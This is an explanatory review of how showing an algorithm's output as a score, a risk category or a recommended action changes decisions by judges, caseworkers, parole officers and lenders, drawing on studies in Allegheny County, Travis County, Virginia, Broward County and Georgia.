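# Scores, risk categories and recommendations: how the form of an algorithm's output changes human decisions

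## How a prediction becomes a recommended action

A risk-assessment algorithm estimates how likely a defined event is in an individual case, such as a defendant missing a court date or a borrower defaulting on a loan. Courts, hospitals and lenders use these tools to inform decisions that a person still makes. That person may see the result as a number ("22 per cent"), as a named or coloured band ("moderate", or amber), or as an action to take ("release without money bail"). The same calculation on the same data can produce all three.

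The calculation behind a risk score is often simple. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that more than 40 US counties use before trial, adds up whole-number weights for nine risk factors to produce a raw score, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). Designers turn a raw score into a predicted probability by checking how often the event followed in past cases with that score. They turn it into a risk category by choosing cut-offs, the scores at which a case passes from one band to the next. A recommendation also requires someone to decide what should happen at each level of risk. Albright describes this as a normative mapping from predictions to actions, and two people can attach opposite recommendations to the same prediction.

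### Four stages between data and action

The usual terms for this division of labour come from research on automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a four-stage model for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Information acquisition gathers the data, as when software pulls a patient's blood pressure into a record. Information analysis combines the data into an assessment of the situation. Decision selection picks an action, and action implementation carries it out.

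A machine can do more or less of the work within each stage. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) illustrates this with alarms. A master alarm signals only that something is wrong, while a better one identifies the specific critical situation. Both support information analysis, but at different levels. A system that also advises the operator how to respond supports decision selection as well.

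A predicted probability belongs to information analysis. A risk category appears to belong there too, since "moderate" describes the case and names no action. A recommendation belongs to decision selection, and if software then denies the loan or orders the test, the automation has reached the fourth stage. The category is harder to classify than the other two because readers often infer an action from it. For example, a nurse who sees a red score may take it as an order to call a doctor. An action inferred this way is an implicit recommendation, and even an assessment-only tool, which reports only a score or category, can produce one.

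Albright orders real decision systems in a similar way, by how much they depend on the algorithm. At one end, people decide with no algorithmic information. In the two middle settings, they receive either a prediction alone or a prediction with a recommendation. At the other end, a binding rule determines the outcome. Much of the research compares the two ends, or compares unaided people with people who have some kind of tool. If a court adopts a prediction and a recommendation on the same day, a before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of learning the risk from the effect of receiving advice about it. Researchers would need to compare the two middle settings to do that.

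### The judgement that a prediction leaves out

The predicted probability of an event, p, is not enough to decide whether to act, because either choice can be wrong. The decision-maker may act when the event was not going to happen, causing harm C1, or fail to act when it was, causing harm C2.

If the decision-maker acts, harm arises only in cases where the event would not have happened, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × C1. If the decision-maker does nothing, the expected harm is p × C2. Acting is the better choice when

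(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), and so the rule is to act when

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Only the ratio of the two harms matters. People can express it as the number of needless interventions they would accept to avoid one missed heart attack, without valuing the heart attack in money or years of life.

Medicine has had this rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the version by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, which puts the cut-off at 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and corresponds to C2, while H is the net harm of treating one who does not and corresponds to C1. When a doctor can also order a further test, there are two cut-offs, which Pauker and Kassirer derived in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor withholds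 treatment below the "testing" threshold, treats at once above the "test-treatment" threshold, and tests first in between. A three-colour risk scale divided at those two thresholds would amount to a set of recommendations, whatever its bands were called.

The rule also works in reverse, so anyone who sets a cut-off implies, knowingly or not, how bad one harm is relative to the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20 per cent or more. He regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A man with a cut-off of 50 per cent would be treating the two as equally bad, which Vickers and colleagues think few men would do. They suggest 10 to 40 per cent as a plausible range. By the same formula, a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an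 unnecessary biopsy at 10 per cent and one and a half times as bad at 40 per cent. Reasonable patients with identical test results could therefore want different recommendations.

The choice of whose harms to include in the formula also matters. A health service might count harm to patients, while Albright's model of bail counts what the judge stands to lose, which is mainly reputation. Releasing someone who then commits an offence is a visible mistake, but a mistaken detention stays hidden because a person in jail has no chance to show that they would have behaved well. Two judges with the same views of the risk and of justice could still act differently if one of them expected more blame.

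### One case in every format

Suppose a patient has a predicted probability of 22 per cent and the only choice is whether to intervene. Among 100 such patients, intervening in every case would mean 78 needless interventions, and intervening in none would mean 22 missed events. If a missed event is four times as bad as a needless intervention, the 22 missed events are as bad as 88 needless interventions, which is more than 78, so it is better to intervene. If a missed event is only three times as bad, they are equivalent to 66, so it is better not to. The formula gives the same results, because 22 per cent is above the first cut-off of 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent, and below the second of 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. The table shows this patient in each format, with invented points and bands.

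| What the clinician receives | Missed event four times as bad | Missed event three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 9 points | 9 points |
| Predicted probability | 22 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Risk category, "moderate" running from 10 to 30 per cent | Moderate | Moderate |
| Risk category, "high" starting at the cut-off | High | Moderate |
| Recommendation | Intervene | Do not intervene |
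| Binding rule | The intervention goes ahead | No intervention |

The prediction is the same in both columns, but the advice changes when the ratio of harms passes about 3.5 to 1. A clinician who sees only the word "intervene" cannot tell how close the decision was or which ratio the designers chose.

The two category rows show why bands are hard to classify. Bands with edges at 10 and 30 per cent only make the number coarser, grouping this patient with one at 12 per cent. A band with an edge at the cut-off reflects how the designers weighed the possible errors, even though its name sounds descriptive. Readers often cannot tell which kind they have. For example, many guidelines on blood clots in the veins call a five-year recurrence risk above 30 per cent high and one of 3 per cent or less low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues found it unclear how those figures were calculated.

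People who agree on the values can still set different cut-offs, because C2 is a net figure. Suppose a missed event counts as 4 and the intervention does harm of 1 to everyone who undergoes it, including the patients it saves. Failing to act then costs 4 − 1 = 3, and the cut-off is 25 per cent. Someone who forgot the subtraction would set it at 20 per cent and treat our patient. The cut-off is higher still if the intervention sometimes fails. In one version of the formula from Djulbegovic and colleagues, the cut-off is the harm of the treatment divided by the product of the harm of the disease and the share of that harm the treatment prevents. With the same figures, the cut-off for a treatment that prevents half the harm is 1/(0.5 × 4), or 50 per cent.

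Designers of a predictive model can leave the choice of cut-off open. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a study of which heart patients should go straight to an invasive examination, lists the consequences per 1,000 patients at cut-offs including 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 per cent. A tool that issues recommendations needs a single cut-off. Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail for defendants who scored below 14 on a 24-point scale. Albright estimates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

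### How researchers measure deference

Deference here means how far a person's decision moves towards what the output states or implies, whether or not the output is right. Questionnaires about trust do not capture this behaviour, since people may save time by relying on a tool they distrust, or trust a tool and still not follow its output.

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of decisions that match the system's, divided by all decisions. High agreement is weak evidence that the system influenced the decisions. If a doctor intervenes in 90 per cent of cases and a tool recommends intervening in 90 per cent, each choosing cases at random and without seeing the other's choices, they will agree 82 per cent of the time. Two competent judges of the same evidence would agree more often than that, also without influencing each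 other.

A better measure is the switch fraction used in *Knowing About Knowing*, which is the number of decisions people changed to match the system, divided by the number on which they initially disagreed with it. If our doctor initially disagrees with the tool in 18 of 100 cases and changes her mind in 9 of them, the switch fraction is 50 per cent, although agreement has risen only from 82 to 91 per cent. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice, divided by how far the advice was from their first estimate. A clinician who first guesses 10 per cent, sees a prediction of 22 per cent and settles on 16 per cent has a weight of advice of one half. This measure works only when the person's answer and the system's output are on the same scale, so researchers cannot use it to compare the effect of a number with that of a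 recommendation.

Both measures need a record of what the person would have decided before seeing the advice, and most judges and loan officers never write that down. Asking them to do so may also change how they treat the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need a recorded first answer. For each case, it calculates the proportion by which disagreement with the AI was lower in the advised group than in an unaided control group. If 40 per cent of the control group disagreed and 30 per cent of the advised group did, the advice moved a quarter of the people who would otherwise have disagreed. The method counts any movement away from the advice as zero, so it cannot detect when advice makes people disagree more.

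Outside the laboratory, researchers look for a jump in decisions at a cut-off score, a method called regression discontinuity. Patients with predicted risks of 19.9 and 20.1 per cent are practically alike, so if doctors treat the second group far more often, something about crossing the 20 per cent cut-off has changed their decisions. The method isolates the effect of a recommendation only if nothing else changes at the same score, and often something does. In Kentucky, the risk category changed from "moderate" to "high" exactly where the recommendation stopped, so Albright compared the jump before and after the recommendation was introduced. The method also doesn't measure the effect on cases far from the cut-off.

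The last common measure is the share of people who follow a wrong output, a mistake psychologists call a commission error. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which volunteers ran a simulated life-support system with the help of a diagnostic aid. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 21 per cent of participants followed it in one study and 75 per cent in the other. Most of them had not properly checked the readings that would have exposed the mistake. Others may check, find a conflict and follow the aid anyway. Both groups make the same final decision, so only a record of what they looked at can tell them apart.

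Commission errors are close to over-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define as accepting incorrect advice. The stricter definition used here also requires that the person would have decided better without the advice, which excludes someone who would have made the same mistake alone. *Knowing About Knowing* has a measure that fits this definition. Among cases in which the person was right at first and the system was wrong, it is the proportion in which the person kept their original answer. If they kept it in 70 of 100 such cases, the other 30 were over-reliance. Deference is broader than over-reliance because it also includes cases where following the system helps, as when a doctor abandons a mistaken first view for a correct output and the patient benefits.

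Most evidence of this kind comes from novices rather than people who make these decisions for a living. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and 20 of them used novices.

It is also often unclear whether a recommendation based on risk is wrong, whereas a false diagnosis in a simulator is plainly false. Of 100 patients told to have the intervention at 22 per cent risk, 78 would never have had the event. For each of them the advice will look mistaken in hindsight, even if the prediction was perfect and the cut-off sensible. A doctor may also read the risk correctly but override the advice because she thinks a missed event is only three times as bad as a needless intervention, and so disagrees with the designers about the relative harm of the two errors. The cleanest tests of over-reliance therefore specify that relative harm in advance, or plant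 an output that the experimenter knows to be false.

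## Showing decision-makers a number

A software fault once had much the same effect as planting false risk scores in real child-abuse cases, which nobody could ethically do. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report of neglect or abuse for investigation. From August 2016 these workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20. One model estimated each child's probability of being removed from home, and another estimated the probability of being the subject of another call. The software converted each probability to a rank, with 20 for roughly the riskiest 5% of cases, and displayed the highest rank that either model gave to any child on the call.

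The tool sometimes showed a recommendation along with the number. If the removal model gave any child a score of 18 or more, the tool added the label "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case. All other calls showed only a number, including calls that scored 19 only because the other model predicted a repeat call. Comparing labelled and unlabelled calls with the same displayed score would help to separate the effect of the label from that of the number, but the published analysis groups them together.

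### When the displayed score was wrong

The fault was in the live database queries, some of which returned zero when the true value was higher. The score could therefore omit a family's history, although workers could still read it in the county's records. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far apart. The analysis covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate.

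Workers responded to the tool by choosing different calls to screen in. The overall share they screened in stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the agency investigates as many cases as it has staff for. But among calls whose correct score would have given them the mandatory label, the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent after the tool was introduced.

They did not always follow it, however, and screened in only 66 per cent of the calls that carried the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. They were particularly good at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case or provided services in more than half of the underestimated calls that workers had screened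 in, compared with 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that the workers recognised real problems.

Workers found it harder to recognize scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, they treated calls with inflated scores much like calls that had correctly received the same scores. If the overestimated calls really were less risky, the inflated scores may have led workers to order investigations they otherwise would not have.

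The 57 per cent figure does not measure over-reliance, because workers might have investigated some of the calls that carried the label by mistake anyway. Most errors were small, so these calls were often near the cut-off. The researchers could not reproduce the fault in data from before the tool was introduced, so they had no unaided decisions on similar calls for comparison.

Another result is difficult to reconcile with the rise from 58 to 71 per cent. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, workers screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made no difference to these calls, it cannot explain why workers screened in more of them after the tool was introduced. The affected calls may have been unusual, because a false zero lowers a score only when it replaces real history.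 Workers who could read that history might have acted on it without any tool.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers caught so many errors because they could consult the underlying records and had learned the job before the tool existed. Someone who started later, or a judge with a few minutes and a one-page summary, might not have these advantages. The study therefore shows that experienced staff with good access to information can resist a wrong score, but not whether they resisted because the output was a number, since no group of workers received the same prediction in another form.

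### Estimating a risk and weighing it

A number can change a decision by changing the reader's estimate of the risk. It might also make the reader care more about risk and less about, say, a defendant's liberty. Supporters of risk assessment usually assume that only the first happens. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested that assumption with 2,140 lay participants recruited online.

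About half the participants considered criminal defendants awaiting trial, and the others considered applications for government home-improvement loans. Some participants saw only a short profile of each person, while others also saw a predicted probability, rounded to the nearest 10 per cent, that the defendant would miss court or be rearrested, or that the borrower would default. None of them saw a recommended decision.

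To separate the two effects, Green and Chen needed to know how risky each participant thought each defendant or loan applicant was. Asking participants to estimate risk before deciding would have drawn their attention to it, even if they saw no prediction. The researchers therefore divided participants again, so that a quarter estimated risks and the rest decided whether to detain the defendant or reject the loan. For each defendant or applicant, they used the first group's average estimate as the risk the second group perceived, with separate averages for people who had and had not seen the prediction.

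They then fitted a curve relating perceived risk to decisions:

log odds of detention or rejection = a + b × r

Here r is perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points, a sets the general level of severity, and b is how strongly decisions respond to risk. The prediction changed more than people's estimates of risk, since a and b would otherwise have been the same with and without it. For detention, a fell from −2.74 to −3.88 and b rose from 0.60 to 0.87. For loans, a rose from −4.15 to −3.41, while b hardly changed. The table shows what these coefficients imply.

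| | Detention, no prediction | Detention, prediction shown | Loan rejection, no prediction | Loan rejection, prediction shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a negative decision at 30 per cent perceived risk | 28 per cent | 22 per cent | 9 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Perceived risk at which a negative decision becomes more likely than not | 46 per cent | 45 per cent | 69 per cent | 52 per cent |

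In the bail task, participants became more lenient towards people they thought low-risk and harsher towards people they thought high-risk, but the tipping point barely moved. In the loan task, they became more cautious at every level of risk. Under the cut-off rule p > C1/(C1 + C2), a tipping point of 69 per cent means refusing a good borrower is about 2.2 times as bad as lending to one who defaults. At 52 per cent, the two errors are almost equally bad. These loan figures are rough because nearly all the estimates from participants who saw the prediction were below 46 per cent.

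In Green and Chen's simulations, loan rejections would have fallen from 22.2 to 14.9 per cent if the prediction had changed only participants' estimates of risk. Because it also changed how they weighed risk, rejections rose slightly, to 23.2 per cent. In the bail simulations, the change in weighing lowered detention overall but widened the gap between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Participants did not seem to notice that they were weighing risk differently, as those who saw predictions expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not.

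The conclusion depends on applying one group's risk estimates to another group's decisions, and the loan result has another possible explanation. People who estimated risk answered on the same percentage scale as the tool, so they could easily copy its number, while people who made decisions had more freedom to ignore it. If the decision-makers paid it less attention, they would have thought the applicants riskier than the other group's estimates suggest, and would look more cautious than they were. The raw results are consistent with this, since average estimates fell from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent while the rejection rate stayed about the same. But decision-makers cannot have ignored the tool entirely, because decisions tended to shift further in favour of the applicants whose estimated risk fell further.

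The bail result has a different weakness. Participants' estimates of the same person's risk varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. If the prediction brought these estimates closer together, people's decisions would track the average estimate more closely even if nobody gave risk more weight. Green and Chen say their data rule out a related explanation, that the tool simply made participants more confident in their estimates.

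It is uncertain whether professionals would react the same way. Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a better-off one. The experiment recorded only decisions, so it is unclear whether the judges changed their estimates of risk, the weight they gave to risk, or both.

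Despite these doubts, the experiment matters for tools described as providing only analysis. A probability alone leaves the reader to weigh the possible harms, but seeing it may change how the reader weighs them. Green and Chen did not include a group that received recommendations, so their experiment cannot show whether recommending an action would have changed decisions more.

### The same risk in different words

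Other researchers have presented the same risk in different ways. Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, gave written cases to 246 people who work in pretrial courts. Each case described the chance of either success or failure, expressed as a probability, such as "20 per cent", or a frequency, such as "20 out of 100". The researchers also varied the level of risk and the defendant's race, and asked participants whether to recommend release with or without conditions.

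Neither the framing nor the format made an overall difference to the recommendations. Participants were more likely to recommend conditions for a high-risk white defendant than for a low-risk one, but showed no such difference for Black defendants. Because at least some participants took in the risk information, the null result for format is more informative than it would be if none had.

The sample was still small for this purpose. Suppose each participant saw one version, with 123 in each format group, and about half of them recommended conditions. Even if the two groups gave identical results, the 95 per cent margin of error would allow a true difference of about 12 percentage points in either direction. The study can therefore rule out a very large effect of wording, but not one that would change the outcome for one defendant in 20. It has even less power to show whether the effect of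 format differs by race.

Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, tested whether showing the uncertainty in a risk estimate changes decisions. They randomly assigned 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers to see a defendant's risk as 30, 40 or 50 per cent, or as a range from 30 to 50 per cent. Half of the eight versions of the case involved a violent offence. How the risk was presented did not affect decisions, whether or not the offence was violent.

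This null result is harder to interpret. In an earlier presentation of the study, *Effects of Presentation of Pretrial Risk Probabilities on Pretrial Release Decisions*, Rodriguez questioned whether court staff give much weight to risk values. When participants explained their decisions, they often mentioned the defendant's riskiness but seldom the number. If 30 and 50 per cent lead to much the same decisions because people are not using the number, a range between them will too. Participants also saw a risk level beside the probability, and may have responded to that instead.

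A careful reader might have had a better reason to ignore the range. Only the average probability matters for a single decision, because the expected harms of acting and of not acting both change linearly with the probability. Someone who takes 30 to 50 per cent to mean "about 40" should make the same decision as if the tool had shown 40 per cent. Likewise, 20 per cent and 20 out of 100 should lead to the same recommendation. A null result in either study could therefore mean that people understood the information well, that they ignored it, or that the sample was too small to detect a difference.

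Rodriguez warned that the study might be too small to detect modest effects. About 75 people saw the range and 223 saw a single figure, so the margin of error would be around 13 percentage points if half the participants chose release. The sample also grew as people forwarded the invitation to colleagues, and it contained more defence lawyers than any other group and relatively few judges. A defence lawyer's job is to argue for release, so the result may be weak evidence of how a neutral decision-maker would respond.

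Rodriguez and colleagues found that participants either interpreted the number subjectively or made up their own criteria for what counted as risky. Readers need a cut-off to act on a probability that comes with no action attached. When they supply their own, the score can become an implicit recommendation.

Written cases also leave out much of what might make a judge defer to an algorithm. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, notes that pretrial hearings last only two to five minutes. A survey participant can take longer, and faces no blame if the imaginary defendant commits a crime. Time pressure and fear of blame could make the form of an output matter more in court than in a survey, while a judge's long experience of similar cases could make it matter less. The vignette studies cannot show which effect is stronger.

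Both studies also compared one description of risk with another, so they do not show that a number and a recommendation are interchangeable. A student project by Reuter came closer to comparing the two. Reuter gave 122 criminal-justice professionals a case with no tool, with a risk score only, or with a score and a guideline. The score and guideline did not affect participants' confidence, but confidence does not measure how much they deferred to the tool.

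### A Texas county adopts a score

Real courts offer larger samples, but they rarely introduce a number by itself. On 14 January 2013, Travis County, Texas, which had used no research-based risk score, began scoring most people booked into its jail. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) estimates the policy's effect using a regression discontinuity in time, which compares people booked shortly before that date with people booked shortly after it.

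The tool added up points for factors such as age at arrest, employment, drug abuse and past failures to appear in court. A pretrial officer then used the total to place the defendant in a low, moderate or high risk category. Officers often also recommended release or detention, and passed recommendations for release to the judge. The study does not isolate the effect of a score, despite the paper's title, because many judges' decisions followed a number, a category and a recommendation that all arrived on the same day.

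In the 2018 working paper, the policy raised the share of defendants released without having to pay by about 3 to 5 percentage points and cut pretrial detention by about 3 points. In the version published under the same title, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) report a 6.5 per cent rise and an 8.5 per cent fall relative to the previous rates. These are modest effects, and a typical vignette study would miss them. Researchers would need more than 2,000 people per version of a case to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of four percentage points between two versions.

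The comparison of booking dates is good evidence that the policy as a whole changed decisions. Defendants could hardly have timed their arrests around an unadvertised start date, and the researchers found little difference between those booked just before and just after it. But the comparison can't show which part of the policy mattered. Judges and pretrial staff also received training at around the same time, which might have encouraged them to release more people regardless of how the tool presented its output.

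The effects disappeared within about two months, so a six-week study would have made the reform look successful. Sloan and colleagues suggest that judges may have paid close attention to the scores after their training and then lost interest as the novelty wore off. Their evidence on timing is weaker than their estimate of the initial effect, because other things could have changed over the following months. But the county had not withdrawn the tool, so the format alone was not enough to sustain the change.

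## Jumps in decisions at score cut-offs

Comparing booking dates in Travis County could not separate the effect of the score from that of the risk category or the recommendation. A regression discontinuity at a cut-off score separates them better, because defendants one point apart have almost the same score but may have different categories or recommendations.

### Measuring the jump

In a regression discontinuity, researchers line up cases in order of score and keep those near the cut-off. They draw one line through the decisions below it and another through the decisions above it, then extend both lines to the cut-off. The gap between the lines at that point is the estimated effect of crossing it. In its simplest form the calculation is

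decision = a + b × s + J × h + c × s × h

Here s is the distance from the cut-off in points, and h is 1 for cases above the cut-off and 0 for cases below. The level just below the cut-off is a, the slope there is b, c lets the slope differ above the cut-off, and J is the jump. Suppose the share of defendants sent to jail rises by one percentage point with each point of the score. If the line for cases below the cut-off reaches 60 per cent at the cut-off and the line for cases above starts at 66 per cent, J is 6 percentage points. The lines are needed because most risk scores are whole numbers, and someone who scores a point more is usually slightly riskier. Comparing averages on the two sides would count the gradual rise in jailing as part of the jump.

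People on the two sides of the cut-off can differ, as long as everything else that influences the decision changes gradually with the score. Officials can break this condition by manipulating scores. A probation officer who wants to keep a defendant out of jail might lower the worksheet score by a point or two. The group just below the cut-off would then include people whom officials already favoured and who would have received lighter sentences even without a label. Researchers therefore look for a cluster of scores just on the favourable side, and for abrupt changes in age, race or criminal record at the cut-off.

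Those checks do not reveal a second rule that starts at the same score. If a court changes the label at 14 points and also requires a supervisor's approval to release anyone who scores 14 or more, the scores and the defendants will look normal, but J will measure the combined effect of both changes. Albright had to work around this problem in Kentucky.

### What a jump reveals about the label

Suppose a tool puts everyone with a predicted probability below 24 per cent in a lower band and everyone else in an upper band. Two defendants just either side of the cut-off each have a risk of about 24 per cent. The average risk is 18 per cent in the lower band and 32 per cent in the upper band.

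A judge who sees only the band cannot know that these two defendants are alike. Her best estimate of the risk is 18 per cent for one and 32 per cent for the other. If she thinks a missed offence is three times as bad as a needless detention, she should detain anyone whose risk is above 25 per cent, so she is right to release the first defendant and detain the second. If every judge reasoned like this, the detention rate would jump from 0 to 100 per cent at the cut-off between the bands, even though no judge had given the label too much weight.

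Now suppose she sees the number as well. The label adds no information about the risk, because the tool derived it from the number. Both defendants are below her cut-off, so she should release both. If she still detains the one in the upper band, the label itself is affecting her decision. She may take it for official policy, or fear being blamed for releasing someone whose file is marked "high risk". The only explanation that doesn't involve the label is that her own cut-off happens to be 24 per cent, and many judges are unlikely to share that cut-off unless they took it from the tool.

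To interpret a jump, we need to know what the officials saw and, ideally, what they read. If the numerical score is on page four and a judge looks only at page one, the judge decides without knowing the score.

### A ticked box in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, it aimed to keep 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. From July 2002, courts across the state used a points score to help choose these offenders, and the resulting recommendation appeared on page one of the paperwork. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied how using the score changed sentences for drug, larceny and fraud offences.

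A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the worksheets, and the judge received them with a cover sheet showing the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. If the defendant scored below the cut-off, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" was ticked directly under that sentence. The score was on a later page, with no indication of how often people with that score reoffended.

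Defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports a difference in sentence length of 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months, among 9,404 defendants who received a score in the 2003 and 2004 fiscal years. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.3 months, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

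Manipulation of scores is unlikely to explain the jump. Stevenson and Doleac found no obvious cluster of scores beside the cut-off, although a cluster would be harder to spot because the scoring weights made some totals much more common than others. Defendants on either side of the cut-off were also similar in age, race, sex, criminal record and recommended sentence.

A more serious problem is a second rule, which required judges to justify departures from the guidelines in writing. The tick made an alternative to custody count as following the guidelines, so a judge could choose one without writing anything, but had to explain the same choice for a defendant who scored one point higher. The jump may therefore reflect judges' wish to avoid paperwork as well as the effect of the advice.

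The tick also gave judges some information, and those who read only the cover sheet had good reason to treat the two groups differently. But the signal was weak. According to the *Online Appendix*, a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The average risks on the two sides of the cut-off therefore cannot have been very different, and a judge who knew this would have had little reason to change a sentence much. However, judges did not see reoffending rates and may have thought the tool more accurate than it was.

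### The meaning of an empty box

A jump of 6 points at the cut-off could mean that judges became more lenient below it, harsher above it, or both. To find out which, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants eligible for the assessment with ineligible defendants, before and after its introduction.

Virginia had designed the tool only to reduce the use of custody, but overall incarceration of eligible defendants hardly changed. Sentences fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth with the highest. Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges responded as much to the absence of a recommendation as to its presence. An empty box officially meant only that the usual guidelines applied, but judges seem to have treated it as an implicit recommendation against leniency.

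Sentences also jumped at a cut-off in a separate tool for sex offences, which could raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence by 50, 100 or 300 per cent. Defendants just above the lowest of its three cut-offs received sentences about 34 per cent longer than those just below. Although the tool could only authorise increases, average sentences for rape fell by about 24 per cent after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame for being lenient, as several judges had told them in interviews. The tool ranked people without giving reoffending rates, so the other obvious explanation, that judges learned these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, fits poorly. The interviews make Stevenson and Doleac's explanation plausible, but they cannot show how much of the fall it accounts for.

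Judges also ignored much of the advice. They chose an alternative to custody in only 44 per cent of the nonviolent cases for which the tool recommended one. Their departures followed a pattern, most clearly for age. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's risk score, while five or more earlier spells in custody added only 9, but judges had long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Other things being equal, including the score, the recommended sentence and the judge, defendants under 23 received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than those of older defendants.

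This discretion protected young defendants from most of the tool's effect. Introducing the tool raised their chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and Stevenson and Doleac estimate from simulations that the rise would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Discretion did not help Black defendants, who received sentences about 12 per cent longer than others in the same comparison that showed leniency towards the young.

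*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes judges in Virginia who differed widely in their attitudes to risk assessment and in whether they followed it. An average jump of 6 points could therefore include both judges who relied heavily on the tick and judges who never looked at it. In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. A cut-off can have a clear effect on people who score near it even when the policy as a whole fails.

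### Officials who have the score beside the label

The best evidence that a label affects decisions independently of the score would come from officials who clearly see both. COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in several US states use, produces scores from 1 to 10. Stanford Politics' *AI Prediction Tools Claim to Alleviate an Overcrowded American Justice System* (2020) classes scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A judge who receives both the score and the category would see "4, low" for one defendant and "5, medium" for another.

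In 2018 the economist Bo Cowgill tested for jumps at these boundaries, using records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had collected. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports that Cowgill found a non-trivial effect where the category changed. If the judges saw the score, this would suggest that the words "low" and "medium" themselves influenced decisions. If they saw only the category, they may have been making sensible use of limited information.

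The finding also needs caution because "non-trivial" is too vague to compare with the 6 points in Virginia. With only ten values on the scale, people who score 4 and 5 may differ in risk, so a change in decisions between those scores counts as a jump only if it is larger than the changes between other adjacent scores.

ProPublica's data also have a fault, which Barenstein warns may affect Cowgill's result. The full set covers 11,757 people, but many researchers use a smaller file of 7,214, meant for studying reoffending over two years. Barenstein found that 998 people in this file had entered too late for two years of follow-up, and that ProPublica had kept them only because they had reoffended. An analysis of detention that used this file could go wrong, because people in jail have less chance to be arrested again and so to be among the 998. Cowgill's study also seems not to have been published,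 since his CV (Cowgill, 2023) doesn't list it among his publications or working papers.

Another Broward study, *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, compares more than ten thousand court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. This comparison can measure the effect of having the tool, but not the effect of a score crossing from one risk category to the next.

Parole officers in Georgia received a score from 1 to 10 and a recommended level of supervision for each parolee. Scores of 1 to 5 meant standard supervision, 6 to 8 high, and 9 or 10 specialised. Officers could override the recommendation in either direction. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, examined 8,352 people released on parole between 2013 and 2015 whose scores of 5, 6, 8 or 9 were next to a cut-off.

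Officers followed the recommendation in 6,157 of these cases, or 74 per cent. They chose lighter supervision in 1,254 and stricter supervision in 941. (The paper's summary table gives the last two figures the other way round, but its breakdown by supervision level and its averages fit only this order.)

Assamidanov and Powell's counts give a rough idea of the jump in supervision at each cut-off, though they did not estimate it. Officers placed 17 per cent of people with a score of 5 under high or specialised supervision, compared with 79 per cent of those with a score of 6 or 8. At the next cut-off, the share under specialised supervision rose from 13 per cent at scores of 6 or 8 to 82 per cent at a score of 9. Both differences are more than 60 percentage points, far larger than the jump in Virginia.

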